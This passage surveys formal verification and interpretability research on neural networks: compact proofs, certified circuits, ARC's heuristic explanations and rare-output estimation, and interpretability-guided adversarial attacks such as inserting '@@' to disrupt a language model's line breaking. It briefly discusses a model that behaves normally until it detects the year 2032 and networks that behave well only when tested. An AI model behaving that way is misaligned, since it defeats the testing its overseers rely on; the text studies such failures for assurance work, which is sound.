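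You can't assume in a proof that the signs are independent, because the weights are fixed and some input might make the terms add up instead of cancelling. To rule this out, you have to find a reason why they cancel or calculate their sum on every input.

Gross and colleagues met this problem when they tried to shorten the treatment of attention further. The table of scores is a product of several matrices, each also close to rank 1. Approximating them separately would avoid multiplying them out. But when they allowed for the small errors combining in the worst possible way, the error bound for the product was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the accuracy bound became trivial. The only way they knew to show that the errors don't build up was to multiply out the matrices. They speculate that in many networks there is no short, understandable reason why such errors stay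 small.

In a 2025 podcast interview, AXRP's *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, Gross named this kind of noise among the biggest obstacles to larger proofs and described projects that fine-tune networks to suppress it. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) lists a forthcoming paper on this approach by Jaburi and colleagues, *Fine-tuning neural networks to match their interpretation*. Such a proof covers the fine-tuned network, not the original, which is acceptable if people use the fine-tuned one and it still performs well enough.

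The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded Gross and colleagues' work, is more pessimistic. Its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* calls provable guarantees for large networks unworkable as a long-term goal and treats Gross and colleagues' work as a step towards mathematical explanations that don't amount to proofs.

### Proofs after the first toy transformers

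Proofs can help to choose between explanations. Some networks learn group operations, such as combining two rearrangements of a set of objects into one. According to Ayonrinde and Jaburi, two research teams proposed explanations of these networks that both appeared valid but contradicted each other. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, later turned explanations of such networks into compact proofs, and a more detailed explanation gave a tighter bound for the same length of proof. The bound also depends on the algebra in the proof, so the comparison is fair only if both explanations get equally skilful proofs.

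People wrote all these proofs by hand for particular networks and tasks. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to automate them with a crosscoder, which is like a sparse autoencoder but reconstructs the activations of many layers from one set of features. The proof works through the network layer by layer:

$$\varepsilon_l \le K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + e_l$$

Here $\varepsilon_l$ bounds the reconstruction error at layer $l$, $K_l$ is the largest factor by which the layer can stretch a difference in its input, and $e_l$ is the new error at that layer. The stretching makes the bound grow much faster than it would if the errors only added up. If every layer adds an error of 0.01 and can stretch differences threefold, the bound after ten layers is about 295.

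The main experiments used a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories. The bound was informative for a single multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer, which processes each position in the text separately, but too loose to be useful for the full model. Much of the error came from neurons that respond to several features at once, because the proof tracks only the strongest feature at each neuron and has to bound the effects of the others. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature accounted for 30% of the features' total input to a neuron. Training with a penalty on the other features raised this share to 80% but increased reconstruction error by 20%. This reduces the part that needs a worst-case bound, but not enough to make the bound useful for the whole model.

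The intended theorem also concerns the model's loss on its training data, so even a tight proof of it would not show what the model does on other text. A proof covers unfamiliar inputs only if $D$ includes them, and a larger $D$ usually makes the remainder harder to bound.

### Certifying circuits and features near known inputs

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, look for circuits in image classifiers whose outputs stay within a tolerance $\delta$ of the full network's on every image in a small region around known inputs. They join the network and a copy of the circuit so that both receive the same image, then use an automated verifier to bound the difference between their outputs. Their program starts with the whole network, removes one component at a time, and puts a component back if the verifier can no longer certify the bound without it.

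They compared these circuits with ones found by the same procedure but checked only on sampled images:

| Images | Components, sampled check | Sampled circuits that hold on the whole region | Components, certified | Time to certify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
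| Runway images (TaxiNet) | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

All the certified circuits hold on the whole region. Between half and nine-tenths of the circuits checked only on samples fail somewhere in it, even though the region contains only slightly altered versions of known images. The certified circuits are slightly less compact, with between one and three extra components on average. The main obstacle here is computing time, since certification takes longer than the sampled check, which takes less than a second.

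The verifier can also let the activations outside the circuit take any value that inputs in a region could produce. This is a certified version of causal scrubbing, which replaces activations that the explanation treats as irrelevant. When Hadad and colleagues found circuits by the common method of setting these activations to zero or to their average, between 33% and 63% of the circuits passed the stricter check.

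Hadad and colleagues also ask what it means for a circuit to be as small as possible. In their example, a network combines three parts with the exclusive-or operation. One part computes the correct answer $x_2$, and the other two compute $x_1$ and cancel each other. Removing just one copy of $x_1$ breaks the circuit, so a program that tests single removals keeps both, even though the circuit would still work without the pair. They prove that single-removal tests can't miss a reduction like this if adding components never makes a valid circuit invalid. Their combined check on inputs and replacements has this property under certain conditions, including that the replacements come from a region at least as large as that of the inputs.

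For language models, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, present a method for certifying statements about attention near a single input, for example that the same few positions keep receiving the most attention. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, certify how closely a sparse autoencoder (SAE) or a transcoder matches the part of the model it stands in for. For an SAE, they look for the smallest $\delta$ such that

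$$\|h - \mathrm{SAE}(h)\|_\infty \le \delta \quad \text{for every } h \text{ in the region}$$

where $h$ is a set of activations and the left-hand side is the largest error in any single activation. An attack that searches for bad cases shows how large $\delta$ must be at least, and a verifier proves a value that is large enough.

In GPT-2, the proven $\delta$ was typically below 1 for the SAE at layer 1, but changes in wording can alter the model's own activations by that much. Both the proven error and the error found by attack were larger in later layers, which indicates that the SAEs are less accurate there, not only looseness in the verifier's bounds. Retraining the layer-6 SAE with a penalty on its worst-case error reduced the proven bound by about 90% and the number of active features by 81%, to 13.9 on average, so in this case a sparser description had a better guarantee.

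The features still changed a great deal when words changed. Only two or three of the 20 most active features provably stayed among the top 20 throughout the region. A faithful explanation will be unstable if the network is, and Ladner and Althoff attribute the changes largely to GPT-2 itself because replacing one word with a synonym changed its next-word prediction in 21% of cases.

Ladner and Althoff's guarantee covers a region of activations at each layer. The region is meant to contain the activations for every version of a sentence made by swapping in synonyms. Current verifiers can't track all those versions through the model, so Ladner and Althoff build the region from the activations of sampled sentences. They haven't proved that the activations of unsampled versions stay inside it, so the guarantee may not cover those versions. To join the layers into one proof, they would have to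 show that every possible output of one block (an attention layer and an MLP) falls inside the region they certified for the next. At layer 6, the region is about five times too small for that.

Ladner and Althoff report that their method also works on single layers of the other models they studied. The largest of these, Gemma 2 2B, has more than two billion parameters. It appears to be the largest network that any of these proofs has been applied to, but none of them gives an informative bound for a whole language model. In 2025, Ayonrinde and Jaburi described scaling compact proofs to much larger models as an open problem, and the crosscoder result a year later did not solve it.

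### Simplified networks that err in one direction

Abstraction-based verification uses a smaller network that can be inaccurate, as long as the verifier builds it so that its errors all go in the same direction. For example, if the smaller network's output is never lower than the original's, and you prove that the smaller network's output never exceeds 5, then the original's output never exceeds 5 either.

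Take a network with two inputs between 0 and 1 and three hidden units:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\, 2x_1 - 2x_2), \quad h_2 = \max(0,\, 2x_1 - x_2), \quad h_3 = \max(0,\, x_2 - x_1)$$

Its output is $y = h_1 + h_2 + h_3$, and the task is to prove that $y$ never exceeds 5. To simplify the network, you merge all three units into one and give it the largest weight that any of them has on each input:

$$\hat{y} = 3\max(0,\, 2x_1 + x_2)$$

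Since the inputs are never negative, the merged unit is at least as large as each original unit, so $\hat{y} \ge y$ everywhere. But $\hat{y}$ reaches 9 at (1, 1), so the proof fails.

The verifier now runs the original network on (1, 1) and gets $y = 1$. The violation is a false alarm that the merge created, so the verifier makes the simplification finer by separating $h_3$ from the other two:

$$\hat{y} = 2\max(0,\, 2x_1 - x_2) + \max(0,\, x_2 - x_1)$$

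This is still never lower than $y$, and its maximum is 4, at (1, 0). The property therefore holds for the original network, and the proof needed two units instead of three.

This loop is called counterexample-guided abstraction refinement. If the task had been to prove that $y$ never exceeds 3, the verifier would have found (1, 0), run the original network on it and got 4, which is a real violation. In principle, the loop always ends with a proof or a real violation, because in the worst case the verifier undoes every merge and checks the original network. That check may be impossible on a large network.

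An ordinary causal abstraction does not restrict errors to one direction. The exact definition requires the high-level model and the network to be equal, and approximate versions measure how often or how far they differ, regardless of which output is higher. The simple adder never gives a lower total than the flawed network that encodes nine plus nine as 17, so a proof that the adder's total never exceeds 27 carries over to that network. A proof that the adder always outputs at least X + Y does not, because the network outputs 17 on (9, 9, 0). If the network also made zero plus zero come out one too high, the adder would err in both directions and neither kind of proof would carry over. The simplified bracket-matching networks of Friedman and colleagues had the same problem, since some did better than the original and others did worse.

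A proven limit on an abstraction's error lets you bound the network's output from above and below. If $|N(x) - H(x)| \le \delta$ for every $x$ in $D$, then the network's output lies between $H(x) - \delta$ and $H(x) + \delta$ on $D$. The compact proofs use the same idea when they subtract the worst effect of the remainder. Again, it is hard to prove a small enough $\delta$.

Verifiers can skip this step because they merge units in a way that guarantees the inequality, but the resulting model is harder to understand. The merged unit in the example doesn't correspond to anything a person would recognise, and it describes the network's behaviour very badly at (1, 1). A model built this way can support a proof without explaining how the network works.

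### Can anyone write down the property to prove?

A common objection is that the properties people most care about have no formal definition. The method of Gross and colleagues can handle any performance measure that someone can specify exactly, which is easy for "output the largest of four numbers". But nobody has a formula for "never help anyone to cultivate a pathogen" or "never deceive the user". People might prove a simpler property and then trust the network as if they had proved the one they wanted.

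Some useful proofs don't require a definition of good behaviour. Hadad and colleagues, and Ladner and Althoff, both prove that two computations stay close, with the network itself as the standard. If an auditor reads a model's features to find dangerous requests, it helps to know that those features come from an accurate reconstruction, though the auditor still has to judge what is dangerous.

But such proofs still need an exact set of inputs, which can be just as hard to define. Ladner and Althoff want to cover sentences with the same meaning, which is another property without a formula. They approximate these sentences by the region between the numerical representations of each word's synonyms. This region includes points that correspond to no word and leaves out paraphrases that change the sentence structure. Some listed synonyms also don't fit the context.

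Some failures have exact definitions, such as a program deleting files outside its own folder or a model printing a secret key. Proving that these never happen would be valuable even if it didn't rule out other harms. For vaguer properties such as harmfulness, one could train a second network to score outputs and prove that the first never produces one scoring above some threshold. This makes the property formal, but the guarantee is only as reliable as the scoring network, which can also make mistakes on unfamiliar outputs.

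The objection therefore limits the value of a guarantee but doesn't make guarantees pointless. For now, the remainder is the more immediate obstacle. Finding the largest of four numbers has a perfect specification, but the sub-cubic proof still can't account for about 30 percentage points of the accuracy of a network with 8,320 weights.

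## Is there a useful assurance that falls short of proof?

A proof about a network has to allow for the worst way its unexplained parts could combine, even if that combination almost never happens. In the earlier example of 100 small terms with unknown signs, a proof must assume that all the terms count against the right answer, although random signs would overturn that answer only about once in 3.5 million times. Under a proposal by ARC, we should estimate the chance of this as one in 3.5 million until someone finds a reason why the signs tend to line up.

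### Assuming no structure by default

ARC calls this kind of argument a heuristic explanation. People state the structure they have found in a network, treat everything else as random or unrelated, and make a best guess about the network's behaviour on that basis. Mathematicians reason this way about π. Nobody has proved that a tenth of its decimal digits are 0, but the digits show no known pattern, so 1/10 is the natural estimate.

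Interpretability researchers already do something similar. In an image network, they may find that one curve-detecting unit feeds a later one. To prove anything about the later unit, they would have to rule out that any other unit cancels the first one's effect. In practice, they assume that no unit does this unless someone points one out.

ARC also wrote a heuristic explanation of the small transformers that output the largest of four numbers. It roughly follows the cubic proof by Gross and colleagues but approximates the error terms instead of bounding them. Its estimates are much closer to the true accuracy than the proof's lower bounds, but unlike those bounds, they can be too high.

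### Surprise accounting

To judge a heuristic explanation, ARC adds two quantities, both in bits:

$$\text{total surprise} = \text{surprise of the explanation} + \text{surprise given the explanation}$$

The surprise of the explanation is roughly its length. Each yes-or-no fact in the explanation that could have been otherwise adds one bit. The surprise of the behaviour given the explanation is $\log_2(1/p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the behaviour according to the explanation.

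ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs. Its two halves each read all eight inputs, and a final OR gate combines their outputs. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 input combinations. With no explanation, TRUE and FALSE are equally likely for each output, so the surprise is one bit per output, or 256 bits in total.

An OR gate outputs TRUE on three-quarters of random inputs. Saying that the final gate is an OR takes one bit, and encoding each TRUE then takes only $\log_2(1/0.75) \approx 0.415$ bits.

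The NOT gates also follow a pattern. Matching each gate input in one half with its counterpart in the other gives 15 pairs. In the first layer, exactly one input in each pair has a NOT gate, and in later layers either both have one or neither does. The two halves therefore tend to disagree. If the AND and OR gates were random, the correlation between the halves would start at −1 and halve at each layer, reaching −0.125 at the final gate. The chance that both halves are FALSE would then be $(1 - 0.125)/4 \approx 0.219$, so the circuit would output TRUE with probability 0.781.

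Finally, wherever one half has an AND, the other has an OR. This makes one half the negation of the other, so one of them is always TRUE.

| Explanation | Its own surprise | Remaining surprise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| Final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

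A longer explanation is worth having only if it removes more bits than it adds. The pattern of NOT gates adds 15 bits and removes 15.08, so on its own it saves only 0.08 bits. The pattern of AND and OR gates adds 7 bits and removes 91, saving 84. In a circuit built the same way with only two inputs, the full explanation would take 5 bits and the four outputs only 4, so listing the outputs would be shorter.

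Gauderis and colleagues started from a sum of this form, then chose a minimum fidelity instead. Their search can drop the clause about nine plus nine from the description of the flawed adding network. The sum would keep the clause, because it is much shorter than a list of the ten errors. But if the network failed on just one input in a thousand, describing the failure would take about as many bits as listing it (10). Under the sum, there would then be no reason to prefer an explanation that includes the failure, however harmful the failure was.

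The explanation with the lowest sum can also cover inputs nobody has tried. If you had tested only 53 inputs to the circuit and all gave TRUE, "the final gate is an OR" would still have the lowest total. From the 54th onwards, the full explanation has the lowest total, and it covers all 256 inputs. The full explanation amounts to a proof for this circuit, but in general such an explanation would not, and the untested inputs could still behave differently.

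### Estimating outputs too rare to sample

The main use ARC has in mind is low-probability estimation, which means estimating

$$\Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}[N(x) \in R]$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is a stated distribution of inputs, $N(x)$ is the network's output and $R$ is a set of outputs so rare that random samples are unlikely to contain one. If you run a network 65,536 times and see no failure, you can be 95% confident that it fails less than about once in 22,000 runs. You can't tell whether it fails once in ten million runs or once in a billion.

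The difference matters if the inputs change. The earlier change in writing style made some prompts up to 117 times as likely, so it could raise a failure rate of one in a billion to at most about one in 8.5 million.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) ran the first test of such methods on language models. They used transformers with one, two and four layers and eight input distributions, such as random hexadecimal characters or Python fragments, with each token drawn independently. The task was to estimate the probability that a particular token would be the model's top prediction. They chose tokens for which this probability, measured with 4.3 billion samples, was between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$, and allowed each method only 65,536 runs of the model.

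Two of their methods use importance sampling. You draw inputs from a different distribution, in which the rare output is more common, and then correct for the change:

$$\Pr_{x \sim p}[N(x) \in R] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[N(x) \in R]\right]$$

Here $p$ is the original distribution and $q$ the new one. In the flawed adding network, nine plus nine makes up 1% of inputs. If you draw it half the time, half the draws fail and each failure counts as 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, so the average is again 1%. Wu and Hilton used gradients to find tokens that make the target more likely. One version chooses each token independently, while the other changes one token at a time and can find tokens that work in combination.

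The other two methods use the model's internal state and work without finding any input that produces the target. Quadratic logit decomposition (QLD) records the activations just before the model scores the possible next tokens and splits them into two parts that are uncorrelated across the sample. It then combines one part from each run with the other part from every other run, much like an interchange intervention. By default, it assumes the two parts are independent, which lets it turn 65,536 runs into 4.3 billion artificial ones. The simplest method fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score.

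Importance sampling gave the best estimates, followed by QLD. The bell curve barely beat the best constant guess, which Wu and Hilton used to represent ordinary sampling. But importance sampling works only if you can find inputs that produce the rare output. Wu and Hilton's counterexample is a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic hash. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output, yet it's easy to estimate the output's probability by treating the hash as random.

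The ranking also depends on the scoring. Wu and Hilton used a loss function that can't score estimates of zero. Many of the raw estimates were zero, so they first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody would know those probabilities in practice. Using the same models and a loss that allows zeros, they found that importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens. They also found that QLD tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens, and they attribute this to its assumption of independence.

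The new method reaches a rare event through a series of thresholds. If half the activations that pass one threshold also pass the next, 30 thresholds correspond to a probability of about one in a billion. When underestimates and overestimates were penalized about equally, this method beat the others on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with QLD on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, QLD did better because it tends to overestimate. The new method draws activations from a fitted distribution, and some of them may not correspond to any text. The reference values are also uncertain, since an event with probability $10^{-9}$ occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion samples.

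### Competing with random sampling

In 2025, the Alignment Research Center set itself the goal of matching or beating random sampling by analysing the network. Its *Competing with sampling* gives an example in which a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Sampling would need about $10^{18}$ runs to estimate the probability of the catastrophe. Someone who knows about the three conditions can estimate each probability separately, with about three million runs in total, and multiply the results.

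ARC conjectures that every network has an explanation that would let a suitable algorithm estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as sampling does in the same time. The algorithm must be "mechanistic", a term ARC hasn't formally defined. Roughly, it must never assume that the network behaves the same way on untested inputs as on tested ones. Suppose the default estimate of a network's average output is 0, and someone runs the network on 100 of its $2^n$ possible inputs and gets an output of 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic algorithm would estimate $100/2^n$ unless it had an explanation of why the other outputs should also be 1. This caution is meant for networks that behave well whenever anyone tests them but might not otherwise.

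ARC allows the explanation to be as large and as hard for people to read as the network, because an algorithm will use it. The approach therefore tries to provide the assurance people want from a compact abstraction without producing one.

The most developed result is in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026), which studies multilayer perceptrons with random weights and inputs drawn from a bell curve. The algorithm tracks cumulants, numbers that summarise a distribution. The lowest-order cumulants are means, variances and covariances, and the higher-order ones measure how far the distribution departs from a bell curve. Starting from the cumulants of the inputs, the algorithm approximates those of each layer in turn, without running the network. For example, if a unit's input follows a standard bell curve and the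 unit sets negative values to zero, a formula gives its average output as $1/\sqrt{2\pi} \approx 0.40$.

For a network of width $n$ and a typical error of $\varepsilon$, sampling takes time proportional to $n^2/\varepsilon^2$, and the best version of the algorithm takes time proportional to $n/\varepsilon^2$. The proof covers small enough errors, a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions. In experiments at width 256, the algorithm's squared error was around 1,000 times smaller than sampling's with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times smaller with four, for the same number of arithmetic operations. With eight layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* adds that the algorithms often take longer to run in practice, because nobody has optimised the code for the hardware.

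The advantage was larger for rare events. Wu and colleagues estimated how often an output exceeds a high threshold, using about as much arithmetic as running 5,695 samples. Their relative error was below 30% even for probabilities around one in 570,000, a hundred times too small for that many samples to detect. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* invites others to improve on these algorithms, with at least $100,000 in prizes.

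### If the default assumptions are wrong

An estimate that assumes independence can be wrong by an enormous factor. If the same inputs trigger all three conditions in ARC's example, the probability of a catastrophe is one in a million, which is a trillion times the estimate. Such a connection is most likely to have gone unnoticed on unusual inputs. A high estimate is therefore easier to use than a low one, because it can prompt a search for real failures, while a low one is only as reliable as its assumptions.

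*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), accepts that such an estimator "could have terrible performance". But it conjectures that a badly wrong estimate always has a structural cause, which someone could give the algorithm as advice. Even if that's true, someone still has to find the cause. The researcher admits that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type. An older ARC post, *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, named the search for sufficiently specific explanations as a candidate for the plan's main technical risk.

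Some structure may be impossible to find in a finished network. Most cryptographers believe that you can scramble a program so that nobody can efficiently learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs, and you could do the same to a network's weights. ARC therefore plans to monitor training and record structure as it forms. That wouldn't help an outside auditor who receives only the finished weights.

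An estimate also holds only for the stated input distribution. The flawed adding network fails on 1% of inputs if X and Y are independent, but on 10% if a user always enters the same digit twice. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives a harder example, a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Wu and Hilton suggest using a distribution wide enough to give at least a small probability to every input the model might receive in use. If signs of the year 2032 had a probability of one in a million and always led to failure, the estimate should be at least one in a million. But the wider the distribution, the smaller the probabilities the method has to estimate accurately. Suppose a shift in the inputs makes failures a million times as likely. An estimated failure rate of $10^{-12}$ would then predict a rate of one in a million after the shift, but if the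 true rate were $10^{-9}$, the model would fail on one input in a thousand.

For ordinary data, the ARC researcher proposes learning the input distribution from samples while still analysing the network mechanistically. The researcher argues that ordinary data hasn't been shaped to fool testers, as the network may have been by its training. The argument is less convincing for jailbreaks, because people write them to cause failures.

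The evidence comes from small or untrained networks. Parulekar and Liu considered only networks with up to four layers, independent tokens and single-token outputs, and they describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence that needs other checks. ARC compares its result on random networks to the base case of a proof by induction, since every network starts out random. Extending it to trained networks is much harder, because training can make particular higher-order cumulants important, and the current algorithm would ignore them. By late 2025, ARC had reported substantial but incomplete progress on networks with two layers of weights in which only the second is trained.

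## Can a substantially incomplete abstraction help to find adversarial examples?

An abstraction can help to find an adversarial example even if it is wrong about almost everything else. A tester can confirm a suspected failure just by running the network, without the assumptions needed to estimate how often it fails, and one example is enough to show that it can fail. An abstraction used to support a guarantee has to be right on every input the guarantee covers, or wrong by a bounded amount, because one exception refutes the guarantee.

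An abstraction can be wrong about most of the inputs it suggests and still help find adversarial examples. Suppose a network fails on 1 in 100,000 random inputs, so a tester who runs 1,000 of them finds 0.01 failures on average. Now suppose an abstraction suggests 1,000 inputs that might cause trouble, and the network fails on 3% of them. The abstraction was wrong about 97% of its suggestions, far too many for a guarantee, but the tester finds 30 failures. Finding that many with random inputs would take about three million tries.

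The abstraction also costs something to build. Let $q_g$ be the failure rate among $n$ suggested inputs, $q_r$ the failure rate among random inputs, and $c$ the number of extra runs that the cost of the abstraction would have paid for. The guided search finds more failures for the same money if

$$n\,q_g > (n + c)\,q_r$$

With the numbers above, $c$ has to be below about three million. Three million runs of a very small network may cost less than a day of a researcher's time, so random testing can be cheaper for such a network. The abstraction has a bigger advantage when failures are rarer or runs are more expensive.

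All this assumes that the tester can recognise a failure. That's often easy with inputs they build themselves, because they know the right answer.

### Searching where the abstraction departs from the task

The tester constructs inputs on which the rule the network should follow and the rule it does follow, according to the abstraction, give different answers, then runs the network on them. If the network makes the predicted mistake, the tester has an adversarial example and some evidence for the abstraction. If the network answers correctly, either the abstraction is wrong about the rule or something the abstraction leaves out has corrected the answer. The tester then revises the abstraction and tries again. Counterexample-guided refinement uses a similar loop to reach a proof.

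An abstraction that matches the intended task exactly doesn't point the tester to any adversarial examples. The simple adder, for example, gives no reason to try nine plus nine. To find them, it's more useful to know one shortcut the network takes than to know accurately how it usually succeeds.

The clearest recent example comes from OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, studied how such a network, trained on Python code, closes a list. It should write "]" after a flat list and "]]" after a nested one. A programmer would count the brackets that are still open. The network instead does the following, according to the circuit they found:

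1. It marks every opening bracket.
2. An attention head averages these marks over all the text so far, and the network treats the average as the nesting depth.
3. A second head compares the average with a threshold, and the network writes "]]" if the average is high enough.

An average depends on how much text there is, and it includes brackets that have nothing to do with the list. The table uses invented numbers, with a threshold of 0.15:

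| Text so far | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Circuit's answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | ] | ] |
| Nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | ]] | ]] |
| Long nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | ] | ]] |
| Flat list after a comment with two unmatched brackets | 3 | 15 | 0.20 | ]] | ] |

The real network makes both mistakes. When Gao and colleagues put unmatched opening brackets in a code comment before a flat list, the network closed the list with two brackets. When they made a nested list very long, it closed the list with only one. The second mistake varied with the strength of the network's depth signal, as you would expect if the extra text diluted the average. It occurred in both the isolated circuit and the full network, and in ordinary dense networks of similar ability.

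The three-step account is far from complete. It leaves out 11 other attention channels and 48 neurons that belong to the circuit, and the six channels it covers have 283 connections to the rest of the network. Gao and colleagues are only "reasonably confident" in it, and only for inputs like those in their task. But it correctly describes the averaging, and both attacks follow from that.

They spent about a day interpreting each of three circuits and describe attacks based on one of them. They present these attacks as demonstrations, so it's hard to say how often attacks suggested by this kind of analysis would succeed.

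### Line breaks, sharks and turtles

A similar case involves a much larger model. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*. The model has to track how many characters have passed since the last line break, and some of its attention heads do this by attending to that break. The same heads have also learned to attend to "@@", which has a special role in git diffs (listings of changes to code).

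This suggests an attack in which "@@" is inserted into ordinary text. The heads attend to it instead of the line break, and the model's predictions about where the line should end get worse. Other character pairs common in code, such as ">>" and "}}", also disrupt the predictions, while random pairs have very little effect, so strange characters alone don't cause the problem. Misplaced line breaks are harmless, but the case shows that researchers can find a weakness in a commercial model while understanding only a tiny part of it.

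The approach is older than these examples. Google Research's *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* describes a map of the activations that a million images produce in InceptionV1, a network that sorts images into 1,000 classes. According to the full article of the same title, the map shows why adding a picture of a baseball to an image changes the network's answer from "grey whale" to "great white shark". The likely reason is that the ball's red seams look a little like a shark's mouth. An atlas has no high-level variables and does not require testing with interventions, so it is much less than a causal abstraction. It also depends on the images used to make it.

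In 2020, Mu and Andreas used short logical descriptions of single neurons, such as "water that isn't blue", to design similar copy-and-paste attacks. In a teaching example, students study a small transformer that classifies strings of brackets as balanced or unbalanced. Once they have worked out how it detects a bracket that closes too early, they can hide one such mistake among long, correctly nested stretches, and the network classifies some of these strings as balanced.

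In *One Thing to Fool them All* (2021), Casper and colleagues worked in the opposite direction. They first used an automated search to find image features that fool a classifier, then used what they saw to design copy-and-paste attacks with natural images. In one test, they placed a printed patch that looks like an owl near a pair of jeans. The patch changed the network's classification from jeans, with 98% confidence, to loggerhead turtle, with 93% confidence.

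All these tasks are simple, and people know exactly what the right answer is. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) points out that most successful mechanistic explanations come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs, and that agents add further difficulties because they act over many steps. It's therefore unclear how often anyone could find a usable shortcut in a model that is browsing the web or managing a software project.

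### Searching for inputs on which the circuit and the network disagree

A tester can also look for inputs on which the abstraction does not match the network. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) did this for three published circuits, each for a different task. In indirect object identification (IOI), GPT-2 small has to name the person who receives something. In the "greater-than" task, the same model completes a sentence about an event that began in, say, 1694 and has to give a later year. In the docstring task, a small transformer predicts the next parameter name in a Python function's documentation.

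For each task, they combined 1,000 ordinary prompts with 1,000 corrupted ones. They ran the circuit on the ordinary prompt, and everything outside the circuit got its activations from the corrupted prompt. They then measured how far the circuit's predictions were from the network's with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(M \,\|\, C) = \sum_t M(t) \ln \frac{M(t)}{C(t)}$$

Here $M(t)$ and $C(t)$ are the probabilities that the network and the circuit give to token $t$. The divergence is zero if these probabilities are the same for every token. If the network gives a token a probability of 1 and the circuit gives it 0.001, the divergence is about 6.9.

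| Task | Mean | 99th percentile | Worst pair found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| IOI | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |

Even the average for IOI is poor, partly because uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso mixed prompts more freely than the people who found the circuit, who had kept the place and the object the same in both prompts. Matching the prompts improved the average, but the worst IOI case was still more than 15 standard deviations above it. The greater-than circuit did much better, and its most likely answer was the same as the network's in its ten worst cases.

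In the ten worst cases for IOI, the network always predicted the right name, while the circuit usually predicted "them". So these inputs are adversarial examples for the abstraction, not the network. They can still help us search for the network's own failures, because they show where the omitted computation matters. Six of the ten involve a kiss or a necklace, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect that parts of the network outside the circuit become active when the object is romantic.

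Those six cases are weak evidence by themselves, because three of the eight possible objects are romantic (the third is a ring) and the same sentence about a kiss appears four times in the list. But uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso report further support for the pattern, and according to the published explanation, the object shouldn't matter. A tester would have good reason to try other objects next.

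Their method finds bad cases by drawing a large random sample and looking at the worst of it. They calculate how large the sample has to be. With 1,282 independent draws, you can be 95% confident that the value 96% of the way up the sample is at least as high as the true 95th percentile. A similar bound on the 99.9th percentile, with 99.9% confidence and a finer margin, takes about 31,000 draws. No sample size gives a similar bound on the single worst input, which could be far worse than anything in the sample.

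### Failures caused by what the abstraction leaves out

The bracket counter fails because of a step that the circuit includes, but an abstraction can't help to find failures caused by computation it omits. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) measured how common such failures are by checking whether circuits reproduce a network's wrong answers as well as its right ones.

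On 100,000 IOI prompts, GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name 884 times. Zhang and colleagues ran several circuits with all activations outside the circuit set to their averages, and recorded how often each gave the same answer as the network:

| Circuit | Agreement when the network is right | Agreement when the network is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| IOI, found by hand (26 heads) | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| IOI, found automatically (402 connections) | 97.3% | 11.8% |
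| IOI, found automatically (6,498 connections) | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Docstring, found by hand (8 heads) | 77.1% | 35.8% |
| Docstring, found automatically (500 connections) | 65.6% | 69.4% |

The network is wrong on less than 1% of IOI prompts, so the hand-made circuit agrees with it about 98.8% of the time, even though the circuit fails to reproduce about 85% of the network's errors. The last row shows that a circuit can reproduce errors just as accurately as correct answers, though that row's circuit isn't very accurate on either.

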